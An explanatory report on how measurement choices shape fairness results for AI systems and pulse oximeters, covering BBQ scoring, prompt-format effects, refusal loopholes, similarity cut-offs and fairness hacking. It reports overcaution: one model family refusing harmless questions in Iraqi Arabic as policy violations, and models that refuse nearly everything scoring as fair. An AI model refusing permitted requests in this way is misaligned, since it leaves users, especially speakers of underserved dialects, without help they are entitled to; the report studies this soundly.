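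An absolute limit is reasonable for deciding whether to use the cameras, since a false alert for one Black woman in 3,700 is a much smaller problem than one in 370. But a system can meet that limit even if all its false alerts are for people in one group. No white volunteer had a false alert at this threshold, even with the list of 180,000.

The size of a rate also depends on what the evaluator divides by. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from London's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, but the false positive rate was 0.0003% because its denominator includes the many people who passed a camera without triggering an alert. The 0.5% figure matters to someone an officer has just stopped, and the 0.0003% figure to someone deciding whether to walk past a camera.

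### Averages of ordered grades

Comparing error rates by ratio instead of difference is equivalent to putting them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Error rates have a natural unit, but harm grades only indicate order. Renumbering the grades can create a disparity, as in the earlier example of posts in two dialects, and either group can come out worse depending on the numbering.

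Suppose half of a chatbot's replies to group A have a harm grade of 2 and half have a grade of 4, while every reply to group B has a grade of 3. Both averages are 3. Renumbering the top grade from 4 to 6 raises group A's average to 4, so its replies look more harmful than group B's. Changing the 2 to a 1 instead lowers group A's average to 2.5, so its replies look less harmful. Group A's replies look more harmful whenever the step from 3 to 4 is larger than the step from 2 to 3, so the comparison depends on which step is the larger increase in harm.

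Using a cut-off instead of an average doesn't avoid the problem. If "harmful" means a grade of at least 4, 50% of the replies to group A and 0% of the replies to group B are harmful. If it means at least 3, the figures are 50% and 100%.

The choice of scale can change whether a gap in test scores appears to grow. Researchers had found that the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children grew in the first years of school, which might suggest that schools were making it worse. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) rescaled the scores from two large surveys without changing the children's rank order. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

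Suppose every Black child scores 25 and every white child 30 when they enter kindergarten, and that they score 90 and 100 in third grade. The gap grows from 5 points to 10. But if we take natural logarithms of the scores, the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.11. We can't say which scale is right unless we know whether going from 25 to 30 represents more learning than going from 90 to 100.

AI evaluators often average severity ratings from one to five, and the numbers they assign to the grades can determine whether a gap between groups appears to shrink, grow or stay the same from one version of a model to the next. Suppose an update lowers the grade of every reply to group A from 5 to 3 and of every reply to group B from 4 to 2. The gap is one grade before and after. If an evaluator numbered the top grade 10 because it covers advice that could kill someone, the gap would fall from 6 to 1. If an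 evaluator considered 3 the first serious grade and numbered the grades 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, the gap would rise from 1 to 3.

The best reply to this argument is that anchoring some scales to real outcomes rules out most of the alternatives. Bond and Lang, in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average education that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. On this scale the gap at first seemed to grow rapidly, but random error in the tests had made it look too small. After they corrected for that error, the gap was large and roughly constant across grades.

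Anchoring scores to an outcome still requires choosing the outcome. Scaling the scores by later income instead of education might give a different result, and the chosen outcome could reflect unequal treatment, as the cost of care did in US health programmes. An evaluator of harmful replies may also have no record of what happened to the people who received them, but severity grades could still be anchored to something like the share of users who needed medical help after following advice of each grade.

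People can sometimes compare the groups without agreeing on exactly how harmful each grade is. If everyone accepts that each step up the scale adds more harm than the step before, the replies to group A in the first example are worse on average than those to group B. It also follows that the update reduced the gap between the groups, because the step from 4 to 5 adds more harm than the step from 2 to 3.

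## How test questions and scoring rules shape bias results for language models

Developers often test language models for stereotyping with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One of its two scores behaves like a difference between error rates, so it stays close to zero for a model that rarely makes mistakes, even if nearly all of those mistakes follow a stereotype. The prompt format and the treatment of refusals can also change how biased a model looks.

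### The BBQ questions

*BBQ* (2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions about nine social dimensions that matter in the United States, such as age, religion, disability and race. A question in its style might say that a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old took a typing test, then ask who struggled with the computer. The model can name either person or answer "unknown". This context is *ambiguous*, so "unknown" is correct. A *disambiguated* version adds the missing fact, for example that the 25-year-old couldn't find the keys.

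BBQ also includes reversed questions, such as who found the computer easy to use instead of who found it hard. A stereotyped model names the older person when the question is who found it hard and the younger person when the question is who found it easy. A model that always names the older person gets a bias score of zero, because half of its answers fit the stereotype and half go against it.

The categories are American, so a translation may test for prejudices that few people in another country hold. In *Qistas*, a protocol for testing fairness in Iraq, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) call the Korean version the clearest example. Its developers kept some question templates, changed the groups in others and removed the rest. Some stereotypes also conflict. An Iraqi question about traffic violations failed review because people stereotype women both as less skilled drivers and as less reckless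 ones, so the question had no single stereotyped answer.

### Two scores for the same answers

BBQ has a separate bias score for each kind of context:

disambiguated score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1]

Both *BBQ* bias scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means stereotyped answers outnumber the opposite ones. *BBQ* argues that stereotyped answers do more harm when they are more frequent, so it includes the error rate in its score for ambiguous questions.

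Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 980 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and its other 20 answers include 18 stereotyped ones and 2 opposite ones. The part in square brackets, which we can call the conditional score, is 2 × 18/20 − 1 = 0.8. The published score is the error rate times the conditional score, or 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016.

*BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version, defines the ambiguous score more simply, as stereotyped answers minus opposite answers, divided by all ambiguous questions. This gives the same result, (18 − 2)/1,000 = 0.016. Very different models can get that score:

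| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 980 | 900 | 0 |
| Stereotyped answers | 18 | 58 | 508 |
| Opposite answers | 2 | 42 | 492 |
| Conditional score | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Published score | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The published score helps estimate how many stereotyped answers users will see. For all three models, the excess is 16 per 1,000 questions. The conditional score describes what a model tends to do when it guesses, which matters more if a product or an insistent user pushes it to pick someone. A model guessing at random would give at least 18 stereotyped answers out of 20 in about one test in 5,000, but at least 508 out of 1,000 in nearly a third of tests. The evidence of stereotyping is therefore strong for Model 1 and negligible for Model 3.

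The conditional score is imprecise when a model rarely guesses. If 18 of 20 guesses are stereotyped, the true share could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Evaluators should publish all three counts so that readers can calculate either score and see how much data it rests on.

### Scores near the ceiling

The ambiguous score can never be further from zero than the error rate. A model with 98% accuracy must score between −0.02 and 0.02, however stereotyped its errors are, so its near-zero score adds almost no information beyond its accuracy.

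Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, still includes BBQ in its evaluations of bias and integrity. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's performance in that area as comparable to Opus 4.8's. If two models both correctly answer "unknown" to nearly every ambiguous question, BBQ can't show whether one has stronger stereotypes. An evaluator needs about 47 answers other than "unknown" to have an 80% chance of telling a model whose guesses are 70% stereotyped from one that guesses evenly. Collecting that many takes about 2,350 ambiguous questions at 98% accuracy and 23,500 at 99.8%.

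Some recent models are at the ceiling for only some groups. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released that year, using 22 prompt formats. The table gives each model's scores on ambiguous questions in the formats where they were closest to zero and furthest from it.

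| Category | GPT-5.5, nearest | GPT-5.5, furthest | Sonnet 4.6, nearest | Sonnet 4.6, furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.190 | 0.386 |
| Disability | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.114 |
| Religion | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.000 | −0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gender identity | 0.000 | −0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.000 | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

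Sonnet 4.6 scored exactly zero on race, gender identity and sexual orientation in every format, almost certainly because it always answered "unknown". On age, its stereotyped answers outnumbered the opposite ones by between 19 and 39 per 100 questions. An average over all nine BBQ categories would be between 0.03 and 0.08 in any format, which would hide most of this difference between categories.

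A score of zero on race shows that the model recognises when a multiple-choice question about race lacks an answer. It isn't evidence about how the model writes a reference letter or responds to someone's dialect. *BBQ* warns that a score near zero doesn't show that a model is unbiased. BBQ has been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned its style of question from their training data.

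### How much the prompt format matters

Tang and colleagues studied how much bias scores depend on details unrelated to fairness. They tested 13 models, including 11 with downloadable weights, on 200 questions from each BBQ category. They presented the answer choices in 11 ways, such as lettered, numbered, bulleted or left out, and asked the model to give either its answer or its reasoning first. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

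They did the same with Difference-Awareness, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises when it should treat groups differently. For each model and category, they calculated the share of the variance in scores that the prompt format explained:

η² = variation between the averages of the 22 formats / total variation in the 110 scores

Prompt format explained a median of 55% of the variance in disambiguated BBQ scores and 61% in ambiguous ones. These figures are somewhat too high, because the averages of 22 formats would differ by chance even if format had no effect. With five runs per format, the share of variance explained (η²) would average 21/109, or 19%, by chance alone. The table includes the medians after a standard correction for this.

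| Score | Median η² | Corrected median | Range for the middle 80% of results, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disambiguated | 55% | 44% | 30% to 83% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 61% | 52% | 18% to 90% |
| Difference-Awareness, recognising when groups should be treated differently | 90% | 88% | 65% to 98% |
| Difference-Awareness, recognising when they should not | 85% | 81% | 52% to 97% |

Format can explain a high percentage of the variance even when its effect is small. The remaining variance comes only from rerunning the same questions, and some models give nearly the same answers every time. If a score is always 0.001 in one format and 0.003 in another, the format explains all of the variance but hardly matters. The range of scores across formats is a better measure of the effect's size. Sonnet's age score rose from 0.19 in one format to 0.39 in another, which is a large change.

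Tang and colleagues also say that format changes can reverse the direction of the bias. They don't give an overall rate, but their tables list the scores closest to and furthest from zero for 234 combinations of model, category and type of context. The two scores have opposite signs in 17 combinations (7%), none of which involve GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6. The number of reversals could be higher, because the tables leave out the other 20 formats.

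In all 17 cases, at least one score was within 0.012 of zero. These are changes from a measurable bias to almost none, so they are weak evidence that a model can look clearly biased in both directions. Tang and colleagues highlight a 57-fold change for the model GLM 4.7 Flash, but that comes from dividing 0.122 by a score of about −0.002. As with error rates, a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

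Rankings of models were less stable than the direction of bias. In the four examples that Tang and colleagues plot, models often moved from one end of the ranking to the other when the format changed, which can easily happen when scores are close together. A comparison can still be reliable if two models' score ranges don't overlap. GPT-5.5's highest age score was 0.122 and Sonnet's lowest was 0.190, so GPT-5.5 gave fewer stereotyped answers about age in every format.

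The choice of questions can also shift the disambiguated scores. Each of the 13 models' furthest score from zero was negative on sexual orientation and positive on gender identity. The models may share these biases, but an uneven sample of questions would produce the same pattern. A model that answers everything correctly scores zero only if the stereotyped answer is correct exactly half the time. If 100 of the 200 questions in a category were disambiguated and the sample was random, the stereotyped answer could easily be correct for 55 of them by chance, and a perfect model would then score 0.10.

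A model can also get a negative score by answering "unknown" when the stereotyped answer is correct. Suppose the stereotyped answer is correct for 50 of 100 disambiguated questions, and the model answers "unknown" to 10 of those 50 and gets everything else right. Its score is 2 × 40/90 − 1 = −0.11, although it never names the wrong person. *BharatBBQ* excludes "unknown" answers from this score on the grounds that they are a weakness in question answering. This exclusion is reasonable only if "unknown" answers are equally common when the correct answer is stereotyped and when it isn't.

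### Conversations instead of questions

Tang and colleagues propose observing how models behave in a conversation. They take two copies of the same model and give one an identity, for example by telling it that it is a Black physician. The other gets no identity. Both answer a benchmark question separately, then see the two answers and reply again. The researchers measure how often a copy switches to the other's answer after a disagreement:

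shift rate = share of disagreements after which the copy adopts the other's previous answer

They then compare shift rates between identities. If a model switched 30% of the time as a White physician and 25% as a Black one, the change in identity would have lowered its shift rate by 5 percentage points. Because both rates come from the same model, its general tendency to switch cancels out.

The study produced 8 million transcripts from eight models, with questions from three benchmarks. When the model played a person, ten of the 48 combinations of model and identity had a statistically significant effect on all three benchmarks, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance alone. In all ten, having an identity made the model more stubborn. Most of the ten involved models from the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 families, and most involved the identities "Black" and "Older". In six direct comparisons,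 models also held their position more as a Black, older or female person than as a White, young or male one.

In other tests, the copy without an identity was told the other copy's assigned identity. GLM 4.7 Flash adopted answers more readily from a copy presented as Black than from one presented as White, and from one presented as a woman than from one presented as a man. No other model showed such a difference on all three benchmarks.

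These results are more consistent than the BBQ scores, but the researchers used only one prompt format, with no answer choices displayed and the reasoning first. They argue that any effect of the format cancels out when they subtract one shift rate from another, but this is true only if the format changes both rates equally. If a different format made the model react more strongly to the word "Black", the difference would change too. Agreement between the three benchmarks can't rule this out, because all three used the same format.

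The shift rate also covers only the questions on which the two copies of a model disagree. Assigning an identity may change a model's first answers, and so change which questions are counted. A model assigned the identity of an older person could look more stubborn only because its disagreements were about easier questions.

It is also unclear what harm the method measures. A model that defends its answers more firmly when playing a Black physician isn't necessarily treating Black users worse, and most users don't ask a chatbot to play a role. None of the eight models was a leading commercial one. For now, the conversations are useful alongside question sets but can't replace them.

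### Refusals that look like fairness

A model that refuses nearly everything can get an excellent fairness score when fairness is measured by the difference in answer rates between groups. Suppose one chatbot answers 95% of harmless requests about group A and 90% of those about group B, while another answers 5% and 4.5%. The gap is 5 percentage points for the first chatbot and half a point for the second, even though the second is useless to both groups.

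BBQ has a similar loophole. A model that always answers "unknown" gets perfect accuracy and a bias score of zero in ambiguous contexts, and only its zero accuracy in disambiguated contexts reveals the problem. Refusals can also distort comparisons of answer quality between groups. If a model refuses the harder requests about one group and answers the easier ones well, the average quality of its answers may look equal for both groups.

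Alseelawi and Aljumaily designed the Qistas protocol to prevent this. It reports the response rate with every measure of symmetry, so readers can see when a model treats groups equally only because it refuses them all. For ambiguous questions, it reports the stereotyped share of the answers that name a person, along with how often the model named anyone. It doesn't test that share if the model gets fewer than 80% of the disambiguated questions right.

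The baseline for the share of stereotyped answers is one half, although each question has three options. A model that never answers "unknown" and picks between the two people at random gives a stereotyped answer half the time. A baseline of one third would make this model look prejudiced, when its only error was never answering "unknown".

To find unequal refusals, Qistas uses pairs of harmless requests that are identical except for the group. Its statistical test, McNemar's, counts only pairs in which the model answers one request and refuses the other. With 15 such pairs, a 12-to-3 split would be statistically significant, but an 11-to-4 split wouldn't. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to use 50 pairs in total and acknowledge that this can detect only strong asymmetries.

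The test for stereotypes has the same limitation. If a model names someone in half of 60 ambiguous questions, the protocol can reliably detect a stereotyped share of 72% or more among those 30 answers. If a model names someone only 2% of the time, 60 questions would yield about one usable answer.

Qistas doesn't combine its results into one score. In a combined score, a low rate of stereotyping could make up for unequal refusals, to an extent that depends on the weights. Someone choosing between two models still has to weigh the results, but can base the weights on the intended use. For example, a school might care most about refusals, and an employer about stereotypes.

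No one has yet used Qistas to evaluate a model. Alseelawi and Aljumaily registered their hypotheses in October 2026 and will count a result as confirmed only if it appears in two complete runs. They have tested the review process on 58 draft items in 25 groups, and Alseelawi found that 24 of the groups needed correction. Three prompts asked the model to be balanced or equally thorough, which was the behaviour the test was meant to observe. Both researchers disclose that they belong to the team building Iraq's national language model, which they may later evaluate with the protocol. They say they would mark any such model on the published scorecards.

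### Paired prompts and similarity cut-offs

Evaluators can also compare free-form answers to two prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Some evaluators signal the group with a name, which may suggest class as well as race. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) state the group directly. Their framework, CAFFE, starts from 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences and has a language model turn each into pairs of questions or instructions. CAFFE then scores how similar the two answers are, with 1 meaning identical, and counts a violation if the score is below a cut-off. The main cut-off is 0.9.

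The number of violations depends heavily on the similarity measure. The study compared three measures on the same 10,858 prompt pairs. For GPT-4o mini, latent semantic analysis, which relies on how often words occur together, flagged 75% of the pairs. A measure based on BERT, a neural network that represents the meaning of text, flagged at most 6.3%.

Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most violations. But they had no independent record of which pairs were unfair, so they couldn't tell whether the extra flags were correct. By their standard, a measure that flagged every pair would be the best. Their comparison of their framework, CAFFE, with an earlier one, METAL, has the same weakness. For one model asked to detect toxicity, the violation rate rose from about 32% with METAL to 94% with CAFFE. CAFFE may have found more unfairness or raised more false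 alarms.

The choice of cut-off also affects the results. The 0.9 cut-off was chosen partly because fairness researchers often accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality. But while a 0.1 gap between two groups' approval rates has a clear meaning, the meaning of 0.1 on a similarity scale depends on how the measure works. When GPT-4o mini answered questions, the average similarity was 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and 71% of pairs fell below 0.9. If the similarities followed a bell curve, only about 23% would fall below 0.7, the cut-off in the paper's own worked example.

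Language models also vary their wording when they answer the same prompt twice, and the paper describes no baseline for this variation. An evaluator could submit each prompt twice without changing it to find out how much of the difference is due to the group. If 70% of pairs from identical prompts also fell below 0.9, a 75% violation rate would be much less alarming.

Two prompts that differ only in the group they mention should sometimes get different answers. One of CAFFE's example prompts asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and its counterpart asks the same about straight men. A good answer to the first might mention homophobia. Two long letters that differ only in the words "approve" and "reject", on the other hand, could be more than 90% similar. Parziale and colleagues recognise both problems and leave the final judgement to a human tester. CAFFE is therefore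 best used to find pairs of answers worth reading, and its violation rates shouldn't be taken as rates of unfair treatment.

### Breakdowns in safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks test whether a model helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. They often pool the results into one rate, which can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful requests in each of ten languages, and a model complies with 2% in nine languages and 30% in the tenth. The pooled rate is 4.8%. An update then lowers the rate to 1% in the nine but raises it to 35% in the tenth. The pooled rate falls to 4.4%, so the model looks safer even though it has become more dangerous for speakers of the tenth language, which it already served worst.

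Benchmarks of needless refusals can also miss differences between groups. Alseelawi and Aljumaily point out that the well-known XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal for the model as a whole, not as a difference between groups. They found such a difference by accident in Mizan, their earlier test of how well models understand Iraqi Arabic. One family of models with strong safety training consistently refused harmless questions about the dialect as policy violations. Qistas will test for this directly, with 40% to 50% of its question templates written in both Standard and Iraqi Arabic.

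Studies that do break down safety results use different groups. The image-filter study at the beginning of this report compared standard English with five other dialects, and Sabadin and colleagues compared eleven languages. BBQ divides its questions by the identity of the people in them, while the DICES dataset divides safety judgements by the identity of the raters. A model could do well on one of these breakdowns and badly on another. For instance, it might treat questions about Black people the same as questions about other groups, but treat users who write in African American English worse than other users.

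Hu and colleagues found that many multilingual benchmarks don't publish results for each language. An overall average can hide uneven performance. In their analysis, GPT-4 performed better overall than two smaller models, mT5-Base and mBERT, but less evenly across languages. Newer OpenAI models improved on older ones in both respects, so the two goals don't necessarily conflict.

The way they measure evenness could hide a safety problem, however. They divide a model's score in each language by the score that a typical model would get on the same task, then see how much the result varies:

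disparity = standard deviation of (score / typical score) ÷ average of (score / typical score)

If models typically score 80 in English and 40 in Haitian Creole, a model with those scores gets a ratio of 1 in both languages and a disparity of zero. Hu and colleagues chose this definition because developers have far less text to work with in some languages, and it compares developers' efforts fairly. But dangerous advice in Haitian Creole is just as harmful to the person who gets it when other chatbots give the same advice. A safety evaluator who used this measure would also need to publish the typical score for each language, which Hu and colleagues estimate separately.

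## How to check whether a disparity depends on the scale

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a new accuracy test for pulse oximeters that measures skin colour in two ways and requires a device to perform well on both. AI evaluators can borrow much of this design, although they cannot check ratings of "harm" or "respect" against anything like the blood test used to verify an oximeter's readings.

### The FDA's proposed test

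The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft that would replace the 2013 guidance. It recommends at least 150 healthy participants instead of 10, and at least 3,000 paired readings instead of 200. Staff match each person's forehead to the Monk scale by eye and calculate the individual typology angle (ITA) from an instrument reading. They then sort people into three groups: Monk shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. The FDA recommends that:

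- each Monk group contains at least 25% of the participants
- at least half of the darkest group have an ITA of −50° or lower
- men and women each make up at least 40% of every Monk group
- each third of the oxygen range from 70% to 100% supplies at least 30% of the readings.

In a study of 150 people, at least 38 would have Monk shades 8 to 10, and at least 19 of those would have an ITA of −50° or lower. A device would have to meet three criteria:

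1. The accuracy root mean square (A_RMS) over all participants is below 3 points.
2. The largest difference in average bias between any two Monk groups is below 3.5 points when true oxygen saturation (SaO2) is between 70% and 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
3. The difference in bias across 100 degrees of ITA is within the same two limits. Staff measure this ITA where the sensor's light enters the skin.

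The manufacturer has to show each result with statistical significance, so the whole 95% confidence interval must lie within the limit.

The two skin scales can reveal different problems. Broad groups could hide a trend within shades 1 to 4, and a straight line fitted to ITA could miss a problem that affects only medium skin.

Martin and colleagues, who ran the EXAKT study, object that the limits may be too loose. A variation of 1.5 points across 100 degrees of ITA would count as equal performance at the oxygen levels they studied. That is about the largest variation they found, and it came with large differences in how often devices missed low oxygen.

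The significance requirement makes the limit stricter, because a device that truly varied by 1.5 points would pass only about one time in 40. But the objection still applies to slightly smaller variations. Because none of the three criteria directly limits missed cases, the imaginary oximeter described earlier, which reads one point higher on darker skin, could meet them all and still miss low oxygen much more often in people with darker skin.

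### Which devices pass

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults and applied four sets of rules to the results, two then in force and two that the researchers expected from the FDA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The table shows the results for groups of 24 participants.

| Rules | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
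| ISO 2017 (A_RMS of 4% or less) | 28 |
| FDA 2013 (A_RMS of 3% or less) | 22 |
| Expected ISO rules (A_RMS and differential bias) | 21 |
| Expected FDA rules | 1 |

Only 11 devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the whole oxygen range, and more devices passed when the groups were larger than 24. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 33 of the devices treat people unequally.

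Small groups make it hard to show that a disparity is small. Suppose a study compares six people with dark skin and six with light skin. As before, the device's bias varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each person's readings vary around that bias with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each person has ten readings at the higher oxygen levels, the standard error of the difference in bias is √(2 × (1 + 4/10) / 6), or about 0.68 points. The measured difference would have to be within about 0.16 points of zero to rule out a true difference of 1.5 points. A device with no disparity would meet that condition less than one time in five. With 50 people in each group, it would almost always rule out a 1.5-point difference.

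Industry groups objected to the number of participants. According to *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the Medical Device Manufacturers Association called 150 arbitrary and compared it with the 24 in ISO's planned revision. The association and AdvaMed, another trade group, warned that laboratories might lack the capacity for such large studies, which could cause shortages. AdvaMed also feared that makers of home oximeters would avoid the test by selling the devices as wellness products, which the FDA doesn't review.

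The manufacturers have a point about the exact number, because under the assumptions above, about 75 people would usually be enough for a device with no disparity. But 24 people would be far too few for the FDA's limits, and a test with 150 would also give a device with a half-point disparity a good chance of passing.

The trade association also complained that the FDA and ISO divide the Monk scale differently. Recording each person's shade would solve part of this problem, because a manufacturer could then calculate results for both sets of groups from one study. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports that ISO's 2025 draft required at least six people from the three darkest shades and six from the lightest ones. A study that met the FDA's quotas could therefore probably meet ISO's too.

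The FDA's proposal was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the FDA will do it if resources permit. That is a small step up from the previous year's "under construction" list. The revised ISO standard, published in April 2026, is newer than the proposal and is the only one of the two that is final.

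The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that Medtronic says its updated oximeter already exceeds the draft's requirements. Philips says the accuracy of its new sensor varies by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. If "accuracy" here means A_RMS, this is weak evidence of equal performance, because the imaginary oximeter's A_RMS also differs by only 0.2 points between the two groups.

The FDA plans a public web page listing devices shown to perform comparably across skin colours, and those devices could carry a statement on their labels. The American Medical Association also asked for warnings on devices known to be less accurate for some patients, because a missing statement could mean either that a device failed testing or that nobody tested it.

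### A procedure for AI evaluations

An AI evaluator can use a similar approach to find out whether a disparity depends on how they measured it:

1. **Keep the raw attribute.** Store the ITA, the dialect probability or the exact age as well as the category. Keep every rater's verdict and every score the system produced, so that other people can regroup the data or change the cut-off. The FDA asks manufacturers for each participant's Monk shade and ITA, and for a list of every pair of readings. Where such data are sensitive, an evaluator can give outside researchers controlled access instead of publishing them.
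2. **Fix the main analysis in advance.** Write down the groups, the reference, the measure, the cut-off and the smallest gap that would matter before seeing any results.
3. **Recompute the result under several defensible schemes.** Change one choice at a time to see which of them affects the gap. Leave out schemes with a known fault, such as a colour chart that the printer couldn't reproduce.
4. **Check the reference separately for each group.** Have trusted raters label a random sample from each group, and use it to correct for the judge model's errors in that group.
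5. **Report errors at the cut-offs used in practice.** Add one cut-off on either side, because users may change the setting.
6. **Publish the error rates, their difference and their ratio.** Include the number of people or texts behind each rate.

The next table lists some common results and how to investigate them.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The gap appears only with finer groups | Broad groups hid it, or chance created it | Test more people from the worst-served groups |
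| The gap changes when self-reported groups replace inferred ones | Labelling mistakes distorted it | Find out whether the mistakes are related to the outcome |
| The gap disappears after a separate correction for each group | The judge made more mistakes for one group | Check the size of the labelled samples, then replace or retrain the judge |
| The difference shrinks while the ratio grows | Errors became rarer in both groups | Compare the groups' full score distributions |
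| The gap reverses when someone renumbers the harm grades | The order of the grades doesn't settle which group fares worse | Report how many outputs received each grade |

A disparity that depends on one of these choices may still be real, since merging groups can hide a true gap.

### Running every combination

Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. In a *multiverse analysis*, the evaluator calculates and publishes the result for every defensible combination of choices. For example, four grouping schemes, three panels of raters, three cut-offs, two kinds of error and two ways of comparing rates give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 results.

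The earlier example of a skin cancer program is small enough to work through completely. The program finds 80% of cancers in each of skin colour bands 1, 2, 5 and 6, and 50% in each of bands 3 and 4. There are 31 ways to divide the six bands into two or more groups of neighbouring bands.

| Largest gap | Number of schemes |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 16 |
| 20 points | 4 |
| 15 points | 8 |
| 12 points | 2 |
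| 0 points | 1 |

Only the division into a lighter half and a darker half shows no disparity. A reader who saw all 31 results would recognise it as an exception and could work out why. Every scheme that shows the full 30-point disparity has a group containing only band 3, band 4 or both, while the other schemes group those bands with better-served ones.

The share of schemes that show the full gap is not a probability, because it depends on which schemes the evaluator includes. Here 16 of the 31 schemes show the full gap, but only 3 of the 15 schemes with two or three groups do. Adding more versions of the same scheme can also change the share. The useful information is the range of results and the choices that produce it.

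These are the program's true detection rates. In a real test, chance would widen the gaps, especially in schemes with many small groups. Shuffling the group labels is a useful check here too, if the evaluator reruns the whole multiverse after each shuffle.

A multiverse also can't reveal an error that all its analyses share. If the evaluator checks every result against the same biased judge, 144 analyses can agree and all be wrong.

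### Fairness hacking

People can also try different analyses and report only the one that makes a system look fair. This is called *fairness hacking*, after *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. A company can change the groups, for example by reporting results only for the lighter and darker halves of a skin-tone scale. It can also keep the groups and change the measure, such as by reporting accuracy when the error rates look bad.

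A manufacturer can also improve its chance of passing by choosing the test sample. In the study of 34 oximeters, 18 devices could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included. Suppose a borderline device would pass with 30% of possible groups of participants. A manufacturer that ran three separate studies and submitted only the best would have a 66% chance of passing (1 − 0.7³).

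The FDA's draft includes some protection against this. Manufacturers should select healthy volunteers consecutively from those available, without reusing people from the study that calibrated the device. They should analyze everyone who enrolled, including people with missing readings, and explain why any data are missing. These rules make it harder to drop participants with unfavorable results, but a manufacturer could still leave out an entire failed study unless it had to register every study beforehand.

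Critics can also search for the result they want. If a system treats everyone equally and a critic makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparisons that use the same data overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, but this creates another way to hide a disparity. Suppose a real gap has a p-value of 0.01, which would be significant on its own. If a company adds 19 comparisons in which nobody expects a gap, Holm's correction, a common method, requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the gap is no longer significant. Evaluators therefore need to decide beforehand which comparisons belong together.

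Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their hypotheses and groups of comparisons for Qistas, their planned test of language models in Iraq, before running any models, and they will publicly log any later change to the plan. They know of no other fairness benchmark for language models whose developers did this. They also promise to report the smallest effect the test could have detected with every finding of "no evidence of an effect". With 100 pairs of prompts, the test can reliably detect a difference in answer quality of about 0.32 standard deviations. In a single subject area with 40 pairs, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 0.52, so they will treat results for single areas as descriptive only.

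### One standard scale or several

If all evaluators instead had to use the same scale, with the same groups, reference and measure, they could compare systems directly, and nobody could pick a flattering combination. Buyers would also find one result easier to understand than 144.

But a fixed standard can be wrong for a long time. The 2013 oximeter test left manufacturers little choice of measure, but A_RMS still obscured the disparity. Developers can also tune a system to a fixed test. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to keep at least half of their prompts private permanently, which should make such tuning harder.

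Using several scales protects against a flaw in any one of them, but it costs more and often requires more people. The outcome also depends on how many criteria a device must meet. Suppose a good device has a 90% chance of meeting each of three criteria, and the results are independent. It would meet all three 73% of the time. If meeting any one were enough, a bad device with a 30% chance on each would pass 66% of the time. The FDA requires all three, which is safer for patients, and larger studies reduce the risk of failing good devices.

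A sensible compromise is to publish in advance one fixed main analysis and a short list of alternatives. The main analysis makes systems comparable, and the alternatives show whether its result is fragile. Evaluators should also decide beforehand what to do if the results disagree. For example, they might agree to collect more data rather than claim equal treatment if any alternative shows a large gap.

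Most AI evaluators can run the extra analyses, because recalculating a gap from stored outputs takes very little computation. Reliable human labels are the main expense. An evaluator with a limited budget would usually do better to label more examples for the smallest groups than to add ten more ways to compare them.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Raters may disagree about harm because they have different values, and no test can settle that disagreement the way a blood sample can settle one about an oximeter.

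A physical reference doesn't settle every question in medicine either. The FDA and the EXAKT researchers could agree on the blood measurements and still disagree about whether a 1.5-point variation is acceptable, because that depends on how many missed cases patients should have to tolerate. AI evaluators make the same kind of judgement when they choose the smallest gap that matters.

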